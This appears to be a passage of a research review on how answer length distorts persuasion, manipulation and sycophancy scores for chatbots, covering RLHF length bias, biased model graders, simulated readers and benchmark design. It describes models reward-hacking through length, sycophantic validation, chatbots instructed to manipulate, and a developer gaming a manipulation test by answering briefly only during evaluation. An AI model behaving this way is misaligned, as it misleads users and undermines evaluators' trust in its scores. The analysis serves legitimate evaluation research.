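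Adding more mediators creates a further problem, because the mediators may affect each other. Longer text has room for more claims, so a statistical model that holds claims fixed while estimating the effect of words leaves out any persuasion the extra words achieved by carrying more claims. It estimates only the effect of padding, meaning words added without more claims. A developer can't use that estimate to predict what would happen if a chatbot wrote half as much, because some claims would be cut too.

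In the conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis on the techniques in the AI's first messages, and the results look odd. The No Facts prompt weakened the fall in belief by 8.1 points in total, but the estimated indirect effect was about twice as large, at 16.0 points, which left a direct effect of 7.9 points in the opposite direction. Read literally, this means the No Facts prompt would have reduced belief more than Baseline if it had used as much evidence. Costello and colleagues don't treat the analysis as proof, and they point out that the No Facts messages used so little evidence that the estimate extrapolates far beyond the differences found within any one condition.

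Randomising length avoids the confounding, because sceptical and interested people end up in every group. But other features of the text can still change along with its length. When Steyvers and colleagues randomised the length of their explanations, for example, the longer ones also gave more reasons.

### Crossing words with claims

An experiment that varied the number of words and the number of claims independently could separate the explanations. None of the three papers does this. Its simplest version has four groups:

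| | 6 claims | 18 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 3 claims per 100 words | 9 claims per 100 words |
| 600 words | 1 claim per 100 words | 3 claims per 100 words |

If length persuades by itself, the 600-word texts should do better than the 200-word texts at both claim counts. If claims persuade, the 18-claim texts should do better than the 6-claim texts at both lengths, and adding 400 words of padding to six claims should change nothing. If padding puts readers off, the 600-word text with six claims should do worst. Claims might also need enough words to be persuasive, since the constrained AI gained little from its 12 claims. In that case, going from 6 claims to 18 should help much more at 600 words than at 200.

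The conspiracy experiment nearly filled three of these cells. Baseline was long with many claims, Concise was shorter with a fair number, and No Facts was fairly long with few. The experiment had no short condition with few claims, and No Facts also lacked reasoning. Costello and colleagues recommend varying the amount of evidence more finely, along with its selection, sourcing and framing, but their list doesn't include length.

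For such an experiment, the researchers should draw the claims at random from a pool that other people have rated as similarly strong and relevant. Otherwise the 12 additional claims would probably be weaker than the first six, and the researchers could mistake a loss from weak arguments for a loss from length. The padding should restate points without adding examples, since an example can persuade people too. Fixed messages would be easier to control than live conversations, where models miss their word targets and participants decide how long to continue. The researchers could also have two separate groups read the same short replies, one with a 92-second wait and one without, to find out how much of the constrained AI's loss came from the delay.

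The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose final opinions vary with a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for starting opinions. The experiment would then need about 1,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect of length. Detecting a 2-point difference in the effect of claims between long and short texts would take about 7,000, because it compares four groups, each a quarter of the sample, instead of two halves. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 11,543 conversations in their first two studies, so samples of this size are feasible.

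## Why chatbots write at length and graders reward it

Chatbots write long answers even when nobody has asked them to persuade. GPT-3.5 did so in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues without any instruction about length. Training is a likely cause, because the people and models that grade answers tend to favour longer ones, and RLHF can turn a slight preference in the graders into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

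### From comparisons to longer answers

Suppose people compare many pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 56% of the time. The developer fits a reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one people will choose:

probability of choosing the longer answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of longer − score of shorter))

A probability of 56% corresponds to a gap of 0.24, so the reward model learns to give the longer answer 0.24 points more. The developer then trains the chatbot to score highly without drifting too far from the model it started as:

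training objective = reward model's score − λ × divergence from the starting model

A larger λ keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, this objective is highest when the odds of writing the longer one are e^(0.24 ÷ λ) to 1. With λ at 0.04, that is about 400 to 1, so a chatbot trained on the choices of people who preferred the longer answer 56% of the time would write it more than 99% of the time. Tripling λ lowers this to about 88%. In real training, scores depend on much besides length, and training may stop before it reaches the best possible score. But a weak preference can still have a large effect, because training favours whatever scores highest, even by a small margin.

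Nobody in this process has to want the chatbot to persuade anyone. The chatbot's answers get longer because longer answers score higher.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI experiment, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on those choices and used it to train a summariser. They tried to limit the role of length by using only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but their models still learned to write longer summaries. After the researchers controlled for length, people's preference for the largest model's summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only to imitate human summaries. Even that third may partly reflect better summaries, because a longer summary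 can cover more of the post.

### A reward based only on length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length played a much larger role. They trained a small model, Llama-7B, on three sets of comparisons: answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and replies in conversations (RLCD). They then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. For WebGPT, only 2% of the rise in reward came from anything other than length.

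They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores an answer's content:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, even if it is nonsense. The win rates below show how often graders, which were language models used in place of people, preferred each version's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning.

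| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the training data where the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before RLHF, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
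| Win rate for the longest of eight drafts | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned preferences, which counts against reward models that were supposed to recognise good answers. But the last row shows that the graders weren't simply counting words. For WebGPT, the longest of eight drafts from the original model averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary draft, while answers from the model trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach its target by writing more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

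The reward models relied on length more than the data required. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, yet length and reward correlated at 0.72 among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length, which is easier to learn than accuracy or relevance.

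Removing the imbalance from the data had mixed results. With WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. With RLCD, most of the correlation remained. With Stack, the chatbot's answers shrank to 148 tokens and graders preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time, so RLHF does not have to make answers longer.

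Later methods have also lengthened answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* tested DPO on three sizes of an open model and found that it made answers about 40% longer. DPO also raised the smallest model's win rate against GPT-4 by 4.7 percentage points, or by 3.2 points when GPT-4's answers were similar in length. For the largest model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. By this measure, DPO improved the answers as well as lengthening them.

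*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys how models raise their scores without doing better work. According to the survey, they most commonly do this by exploiting writing style, especially length. The survey also describes length bias in reward models that grade individual steps of a model's reasoning.

### Padding and human graders

A reward model may favor long answers because it applies a real link between length and quality too crudely, or because the people grading the answers also reward padding. The cleanest test of whether people reward padding is the peer-review experiment that Steyvers and colleagues cited. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and lengthened them from an average of 268 words to 755 without improving them. They repeated the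 summary in other sections, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions in full and pasted in text from the submitted paper's abstract.

The graders were 458 researchers who had reviewed other papers for the conference. Each saw one review, either original or padded, along with the paper. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7 for quality, and the originals averaged 3.73. If we pick one grader of each version at random and split ties evenly, the padded version has a 64% chance of getting the higher score (95% interval 60% to 69%).

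Graders also rated four specific qualities on five-point scales. Padding a review raised its rating by 0.83 points for covering everything required, 0.37 for being constructive, 0.31 for supporting its judgements and 0.25 for understanding the paper. The effect on coverage is the easiest to understand, because a review with text in every box looks complete. But the padded reviews gave no more support for their judgements, so the higher rating for support suggests that length improved graders' overall impression.

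These graders knew the field and had the paper in front of them, so ignorance of the subject probably doesn't explain the result. They may not have read carefully, since they were volunteers and their ratings had no consequences. They also never saw the two versions together, whereas people who compare answers for RLHF see both and might notice that one merely repeats itself. The experiment shows that padding can improve a grader's opinion of a text, but the size of the effect may differ in chatbot training.

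### Length bias as a difference in accuracy

To avoid counting a reasonable preference for better answers as bias, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, measure how accurate a grader is in two kinds of pair:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one is better in the other 40. A grader picks the better answer in 54 of the 60 pairs (90%) and in 20 of the 40 (50%). Its overall accuracy is 74%, but its length bias, the difference between the two rates, is 40 percentage points. A grader that always picked the longer answer would have an accuracy of 60% and a length bias of 100 points. One that was right 74% of the time in both kinds of pair would have a length bias of zero. A negative length bias means the grader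 is less accurate when the longer answer is better.

The formula needs an independent judgement of which answer is better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that without one, a model's favouritism towards its own answers looks the same as a real difference in quality. Researchers usually rely on human choices for this judgement, as Zou and colleagues do, but the peer-review experiment suggests that people reward length too. A model that copied the human bias exactly would agree with every human choice, so its measured length bias would be zero. A fair grader would disagree with people whenever they had wrongly chosen the longer answer, so it would seem biased against length.

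Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can grow longer and stay correct. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), an ordinary correct one (171) and a wordy correct one (477). The researchers checked how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, and whether this changed when the correct answer was wordy. The comparison differs slightly from the formula because the ordinary correct answers were about as long as the wrong ones, not clearly shorter.

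All five reward models had a significant length bias, but in different directions. An older one picked the correct answer no more often than chance at ordinary lengths, but much more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones did worse when the correct answer was wordy, sometimes scoring a shorter wrong answer above it. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect, and warn that correcting one feature can shift a bias elsewhere instead of removing it. Singhal's results are therefore a poor guide to any particular reward model today, though length still affects the scores.

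### From repeated lists to longer paraphrases

Language models that grade complete answers have changed in a similar way. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two.

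Tests of newer graders give different estimates of how much length bias remains. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested graders on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair grader should have declared a tie. Its bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

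| Grader | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score reflects a difference of six pairs and could be due to chance, but the two highest scores are too large to be explained that way. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was an incomplete copy of the longer one, and all five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o therefore seem able to reward completeness without rewarding extra words. Formatting mattered more than length for every model except Llama, for which the two mattered about equally. Four of the five models strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. If longer answers also have more formatting, researchers studying ordinary answers could mistake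 a preference for formatting for a preference for length.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in any of 21 graders; the highest score was 0.010. It used answers from a standard benchmark, one set of grading instructions and a different measure of the bias, and it warns against generalising. Both results may be right. Benchmark answers often differ in quality, so a grader can judge them on more than length, whereas Soumik's pairs were supposed to differ only in length.

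Research on machine translation shows that the same kind of grader can penalise one sort of length and reward another. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave six automatic graders error-free professional translations of one to five segments. In every language, all six graders scored the five-segment translations lower than the one-segment translations, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100. The researchers traced the problem in one grader to its training data, which contained very few long passages without errors. The grader had learned to associate long texts with mistakes, and adjusting for length during training largely removed the penalty.

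They then collected 1,759 pairs of translations to hold the content fixed and vary only the wording. Each pair had a shorter and a longer translation of the same text, which two professional annotators had independently rated as equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer version about 59% of the time, but two smaller language models showed almost no preference. This is stronger evidence of a bias towards extra words than Soumik's test, because people checked that the translations in each pair were equally good.

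### Quality and the amount of information

Some of the preference for longer answers is reasonable. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers features such as correctness, consistency and lack of abuse, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The researchers measure it with conditional entropy, roughly how much of the text a language model could not predict from the question. In this account, length improves an answer only by adding information.

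To test this, they had GPT-4 compare its own ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers repeated three times, which added length but no information, lost more often than they won. So did answers full of broad, unrelated details. When the researchers asked for more or less detail without otherwise changing the instructions, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. They also had people make some of the comparisons, first against GPT-4's ordinary answers and then against answers of similar length. The third row is for answers written to be detailed, relevant and logical.

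| Type of answer | Win rate, GPT-4 as grader | Win rate, human graders | Win rate against answers of similar length, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

People disliked concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, so the preference was not unique to GPT-4. When detailed answers were compared with answers of similar length, their lead over an even split fell by about half, from 11.6 points to 6.0. Concise answers still lost most of the time, perhaps because "similar length" meant falling in the same 200-word band, so a very short answer could be compared with one several times as long.

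This is a good defence of preferring more informative answers, but it doesn't settle how much of the preference for length is legitimate. Human agreement is weak evidence, because people also gave higher marks to padded peer reviews. Entropy also doesn't measure truth or relevance. An invented statistic can be as hard to predict as a real one, in which case it adds as much to an answer's information mass, and a grader that can't check it may reward it.

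In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences dealt with the orientation. The model Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while human graders gave it 5.87. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. Model graders became less accurate as length increased in three of the study's six sets of long documents, but not in the other three.

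Zou and colleagues measured the preference for informative answers more systematically, in models that grade answers to questions about images. They replaced "longer" with "more informative" in the formula for length bias and used GPT-4o to decide which answer gave more explanation and detail, whether or not it was true. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park, but the picture doesn't show it. One answer states this, and the other invents a name and claims that it appears on a bench. The grader chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, correctly replied that the picture didn't show the name.

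As graders on one benchmark, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 59 and 41 percentage points less accurate, respectively, when the better answer was the less informative one. Making the answers equally long reduced these gaps to 45 and 34 points. Across four graders and two benchmarks, it removed between 17% and 39% of the gap. A grader can therefore favour an answer for its false details even when the true answer is just as long.

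## How length distorts scores for persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

A grader that favours long answers can distort any influence score, but length also affects scores in other ways. A longer text may persuade the reader more, contain more manipulative passages because it has more sentences, or include flattery that a short answer would leave out. The size and direction of the distortion depend on what the score counts.

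### Persuading people and simulated readers

When a persuasion score comes from people's own beliefs, length can mislead researchers about the cause of the score, though it doesn't make the score wrong. In the quiz experiment that set Claude against human persuaders, Claude wrote 70 words per chat and the humans wrote 14. Claude's lead was real, but we can't tell from it whether Claude would have won with messages as short as the humans'.

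This problem is hard to fix afterwards because studies rarely report length in a usable form. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies that compared AI persuaders with human ones (17,422 participants, 12 estimates). On average, the two were about equally persuasive, differing by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the estimates varied far more than chance would explain, and differences in length are one possible reason.

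The researchers could give a word range for only four of the seven studies. Three used messages of under 200 words, and the fourth used messages of 200 to 500 words. The researchers coded the other three, including the quiz experiment, as "multiple round dialogue" without giving a length.

They didn't test whether length explained the variation, and their coding would have made the test uninformative. They gave each study a single label, which doesn't show whether the AI wrote more than the humans it competed with. The studies with a word range all used single messages and the rest all used conversations, so comparing lengths would also have meant comparing formats.

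When the researchers analysed the model, topic and format together, the results favoured the AI by 0.49 standard deviations more in conversations than in single messages. The amount the AI wrote could be part of the reason, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of the two formats. But the estimate is fragile, because the researchers fitted six coefficients to 12 data points and format made almost no difference when they analysed it alone.

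Ratings by a model grader add a second problem, because they can rise with length even if no reader's beliefs change. Suppose a grader's ratings imply that a 300-word message will move readers 3 points further than a 100-word message with the same arguments. If an experiment finds that readers move only 1 point further, the other 2 points are grader error. Without the experiment, a researcher can't tell how much of the 3-point difference to remove, since length may affect readers too.

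Some researchers use language models as simulated readers instead of recruiting people. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had models try to talk each other out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. They gave the persuader a wrong answer and told it to assume the answer was true and argue for it. The recipient, which had answered correctly on its own, read the argument and answered again. The persuasion rate is the share of questions on which it switched to the persuader's answer.

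When the researchers raised the limit on the persuader's message length, the persuasion rate generally rose, though not at every step. The rise was clearest on factual questions. Longer messages could have contained better arguments, so the researchers also tested text without arguments.

For this test, the researchers used two small models, Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the recipient. Hunyuan writes out its reasoning before its final message. The persuasion rate was 46.3% when the recipient saw only the final message and 65.8% when it also saw the reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with blank filler symbols, random tokens or a repeated sentence stating the conclusion. The table shows the persuasion rate for each replacement at different lengths.

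| Replacement for the reasoning | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Same length as the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank symbols | 47.0% | 55.6% | 67.8% | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 61.6% |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 68.4% | 77.1% | 70.9% |

Blank symbols produced most of the gain that real reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion produced a larger gain than the reasoning. But repetition mattered less than the last row suggests. A message of the usual length that stated the conclusion once and was otherwise blank had a persuasion rate of about 73%, and stating the conclusion up to ten times barely changed that rate.

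Content still had some influence. When Zhao and colleagues substituted another model's reasoning about the same question, the rate fell to 32.4%, below the rate with no reasoning. They attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. They didn't match the length of the substituted text to the original, but a difference in length is unlikely to explain why the rate was lower than with no reasoning.

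This is the clearest evidence so far that length alone can change an answer, but it concerns a 7-billion-parameter model, and no person would abandon a correct answer after looking at 1,000 blank symbols. The filler may have disrupted the model instead of convincing it, by separating the question from the point where the model had to answer. If so, the model should also have chosen more of the wrong answers that nobody had argued for. The position of the options may also have mattered, because the correct answer was always A and the persuader's was always D. Reversing the positions changed the persuasion rates, although the differences between models stayed similar.

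People seem to respond differently from simulated readers. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, 829 words without evidence or argument reduced belief much less than 588 words with them. An evaluation with simulated readers could therefore rank a wordy persuader above a concise one that persuades people more.

The choice of simulated reader also affects the score. On factual questions, when the persuader shared its reasoning, letting simulated readers reason before answering lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 10.4 percentage points. Telling them to look for unsupported claims also lowered it. Before using simulated readers to compare persuaders, researchers should check that padding affects those readers about as much as it affects people.

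### Counting manipulative passages

Manipulation scores can rise with length even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose each sentence that a chatbot writes has a 2% chance of being manipulative, regardless of the other sentences. The chance that a reply of *n* sentences contains at least one manipulative sentence is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

For 10 sentences this is 18%, and for 40 sentences it is 55%. The chatbot is no more inclined to manipulate in the longer reply, but it has more opportunities. Other ways of counting give different results:

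| Measure | 10 sentences | 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one manipulative sentence | 18% | 55% |
| Average number of manipulative sentences | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Manipulative sentences per 100 sentences | 2 | 2 |

Length can even reverse a ranking. If one chatbot manipulates in 3% of its sentences and writes 10 sentences per reply, 26% of its replies will contain manipulation. If another manipulates in 1% of its sentences but writes 40 per reply, 33% of its replies will.

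The calculation assumes that manipulative sentences occur independently, and they probably don't. A chatbot that has begun to make someone feel guilty may continue for several sentences. In the extreme case, 2% of replies would be entirely manipulative and the rest not at all, so the chance of finding manipulation would be 2% at any length. Real chatbots presumably fall between these two cases, so the rise from 18% to 55% illustrates the problem without measuring its size.

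The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, a chatbot that never manipulates anyone will have 10% of its 10-sentence replies flagged and 33% of its 40-sentence replies. This increase is a measurement error, but when longer replies contain more manipulative sentences, users do encounter more manipulation. A researcher who sees only the final percentage can't tell which has happened.

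Scoring whole conversations makes the problem worse. Over five replies, the chatbot that manipulates in 2% of its sentences would do so at least once in 64% of conversations if it wrote 10 sentences per reply, and in 98% if it wrote 40. When scores are that close to 100%, it is hard to tell one talkative chatbot from another.

Akbulut and colleagues score each reply separately and report the share that contain at least one manipulative cue. Their participants had to exchange at least five messages with the chatbot and could continue for longer. Extra replies don't automatically raise this share, but longer replies still can.

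Length could affect the comparison between the two sets of instructions. Both versions of the chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal, but one was also told to use particular manipulative cues, while the other was told not to deceive the participant. If the instructions to use manipulative cues also made the replies longer, part of any difference in the score would be due to length.

Length could also make manipulation look more effective than it is. A longer reply may contain both more persuasive facts and more manipulative cues, so the effect of the facts could be mistaken for an effect of the cues. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of cues did not consistently predict changes in belief or behaviour. That gives little reason to think a longer reply does more harm just because it contains more cues.

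Benchmarks without human participants vary in how much text they give the grader. Some, such as DarkBench, assess a single reply, while others, such as *CogManip* (2026), follow a conversation over several turns. *CogManip* uses GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the grader, and compares 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models of such different ages probably write replies of different lengths. On a benchmark that measures whether a conversation contains any manipulation, a newer model that writes more could look more manipulative than an older one with the same rate per sentence. If the benchmark also scored whether the manipulation succeeded, length could affect that score too, because a simulated user may give way more easily to longer messages, as the recipients did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

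Dividing by length creates a different problem, because a developer could lower the score by padding the replies. If one sentence in a 10-sentence reply tries to make the user feel guilty, the rate is 10 manipulative sentences per 100. Adding 30 harmless sentences lowers the rate to 2.5, although the user still reads the same attempt. Researchers would learn more by reporting the number of manipulative passages alongside the length of the reply, and by checking some harmless long replies for false alarms.

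### Longer sycophantic answers in the Gemini audit

Sycophancy scores are harder to correct for length because researchers use the word for several behaviours. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews the main tests. An early test counted how often a model repeated the user's preferred answer. SYCON Bench measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT tests for excessive validation of how users want to see themselves.

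Other researchers measure separate parts of sycophancy within the same conversation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rates agreement and flattery separately. Rehani and colleagues found three parts, which they call uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to view obsequious chatbots negatively and excited ones positively.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of eight versions of Google's Gemini, provides evidence that sycophancy scores rise with response length. Keough gave the models 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, in seven categories, including false statements backed by claimed authority, unethical proposals and demands for praise. Model graders scored each answer from 1 (a neutral answer or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic validation of a false or harmful premise).

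In a sample of 1,200 answers, each scored by four model graders, length and sycophancy had a rank correlation of 0.18. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the order of the answers by length matches their order by score. The correlation was weak overall but much stronger in two of the seven categories, claims of authority (0.55) and unethical proposals (0.51). It was also positive in the other categories except demands for praise (−0.16).

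Keough offers two explanations for why longer answers scored higher for sycophancy. The graders may reward length, or longer answers may contain more flattery, "since praise takes words". But when users demanded praise, the correlation between length and score was negative, and the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive. Keough argues that this counts against a pure length bias, because a grader that responded only to length would give longer answers higher scores in every category.

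This argument rules out graders that respond only to length, but not graders with a moderate length bias, because short, gushing answers could be so much more sycophantic than long ones that they score higher anyway. The negative correlation is also uncertain. If a seventh of the sample, about 170 answers, came from this category, its 95% interval would run from about −0.31 to −0.01.

One answer in the audit suggests how sycophancy can make a refusal longer. A user wanted to claim 90% of their house as a home office for tax purposes and asked the model to validate their protest. The model replied that it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest" and praised the user for identifying a clash between modern work and rigid tax rules. Keough describes this pattern as validation followed by refusal. A plain refusal would have been shorter and less sycophantic, so the link between length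 and sycophancy in such cases needn't come from the grader.

A third explanation is that the model's instructions affected both length and sycophancy. Some answers came from models with no special instructions, some from models with a short instruction to challenge false premises, and others from models with a longer procedure that required them to write out their checks before answering. Across the whole audit, average sycophancy was 2.21 without instructions, 1.16 with the short instruction and 1.42 with the procedure. If the short instruction also made answers briefer, length and sycophancy would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Measuring the correlations within categories doesn't remove this confounder, because each category contains answers from all three groups.

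Human ratings can't settle the matter. Keough, three members of his family and one other person rated 73 of the answers, and their average sycophancy ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with those of the audit's main grader. Most of the disagreement may have arisen because Keough, when choosing the answers, favoured those on which the grader's repeated votes had differed. A better test would have independent people and models score answers of the same length.

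### Shorter endorsements on Reddit

The opposite pattern appears when people ask a chatbot to judge their behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study included only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. A model grader then recorded whether each answer endorsed the poster's conduct, and endorsement counted as sycophancy.

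Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter than the others, with a 95% interval of 108.9 to 140.0. The researchers controlled for the model and the post, so the difference isn't due to some models writing less or some conflicts needing less explanation. In this respect the evidence is stronger than the Gemini correlations, which compare answers to different prompts from different models.

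The grader could still have contributed to the 20-word difference. Some answers sympathise with the author for several sentences and then say the author should apologise. A grader that treats any criticism as a lack of endorsement will put these long, mixed answers in the non-sycophantic group, while one that counts sympathy as endorsement might put them in the sycophantic group. The difference therefore depends partly on how the researchers distinguish endorsement from tact.

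The link with length nearly disappeared when Lamparth and colleagues used a simpler measure, a separate yes-or-no verdict on each author that the models didn't have to explain. Verdicts in the author's favour were associated with answers only 15.0 characters shorter, and the interval included zero (30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer).

The same researchers tested whether training a model to write less changes how easily it gives in. They penalised length while training a small Llama model, which cut its average answer from 204 tokens to 170. They then questioned its correct answers and counted how many it abandoned. It abandoned 58% without the penalty and 60% with the strongest one, which was not a significant change. The answers were only 17% shorter, and a larger cut might have a different effect.

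Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, studied the length of a model's reasoning rather than the length of its answer. They gave five models questions about images, such as clocks, pathology slides and mathematical diagrams. When a model answered correctly, they asked again and had the user assert a wrong answer. In some versions the user only stated the answer, and in others the user also claimed authority or said that other people agreed. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model switched to the user's answer.

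The length of the reasoning correlated only weakly with this kind of sycophancy. The correlation was positive for some models and negative for others, and it also varied with the type of pressure and whether the user applied that pressure in the first message or a later one. A model can reason at length to defend its own answer or to justify switching to the user's, so there is no obvious reason to expect a consistent link. Grader length bias is also less of a concern, because the grader only has to check whether the final answer matches the user's.

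### Why the direction changes

The results look contradictory only if all these scores measure the same behaviour.

| Behaviour that raises the score | Link with length |
|---|---|
| Validating a user who claims authority | Longer answers score higher (correlation 0.55) |
| Validating an unethical proposal | Longer answers score higher (0.51) |
| Praising a user who demands it | Shorter answers score slightly higher (−0.16) |
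| Endorsing a Reddit user's conduct | Endorsing answers are about 20 words shorter |
| Giving a yes-or-no verdict in that user's favour | No reliable link |
| Switching to a user's wrong answer | Weak link with the length of the reasoning, in either direction |

Agreeing with a user usually takes fewer words than objecting, while praising them adds words. Suppose someone asks whether it was wrong to miss their sister's wedding for a concert. A chatbot can agree with them in one sentence: "You had every right to spend the day as you wanted." If it disagrees, it will probably acknowledge why they wanted to go, explain why their sister is hurt and suggest an apology, so the shorter answer will score higher for agreement. But either answer could also begin by praising the user's honesty and self-awareness, which would make it longer and raise its score for flattery. If a researcher added the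 two scores together, these opposite links with length could cancel out and make length look irrelevant.

The length of the honest alternative may matter as much as the length of the sycophantic answer. A chatbot can refuse an unethical proposal in one sentence, so validating the user or helping with the plan makes the answer longer. But when a user demands to hear that their idea is brilliant, the chatbot can praise it in a few words and needs more to explain tactfully what is wrong with it. This would explain both the opposite signs within the Gemini audit and the result on Reddit. It is an explanation after the fact, but researchers could test it by measuring the length of non-sycophantic answers in each category.

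A length correction that suits one of these scores can therefore make another worse. Suppose sycophancy scores for answers to claims of authority rise by half a point per 100 words, and a researcher subtracts that amount. Applying the same correction to the Reddit answers would lower the scores of answers that objected by about 0.1 points more than the scores of those that endorsed the user, because the objections were about 20 words longer. This would widen the gap between the two groups, although nothing suggests that the grader had scored the longer answers too high.

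Estimating a separate correction for each type of prompt would avoid that mistake, but a correlation still wouldn't show whether the extra words misled the grader or were themselves the flattery. Keough recommends that future studies hold length fixed from the start. But fixing length may also change the behaviour under study, since a chatbot limited to 30 words may have room to agree with the user but not to explain an objection.

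## The case for removing length from influence scores, and how it is done

The argument for removing length is that an influence score shouldn't rise when a chatbot adds words that don't affect the reader. If graders rate padded messages as more persuasive, the top-ranked chatbot may be the wordiest rather than the most persuasive. A developer could also change the result with a one-line instruction about length. For example, a company that wants a low manipulation score could have its chatbot answer briefly during the test and at length afterwards.

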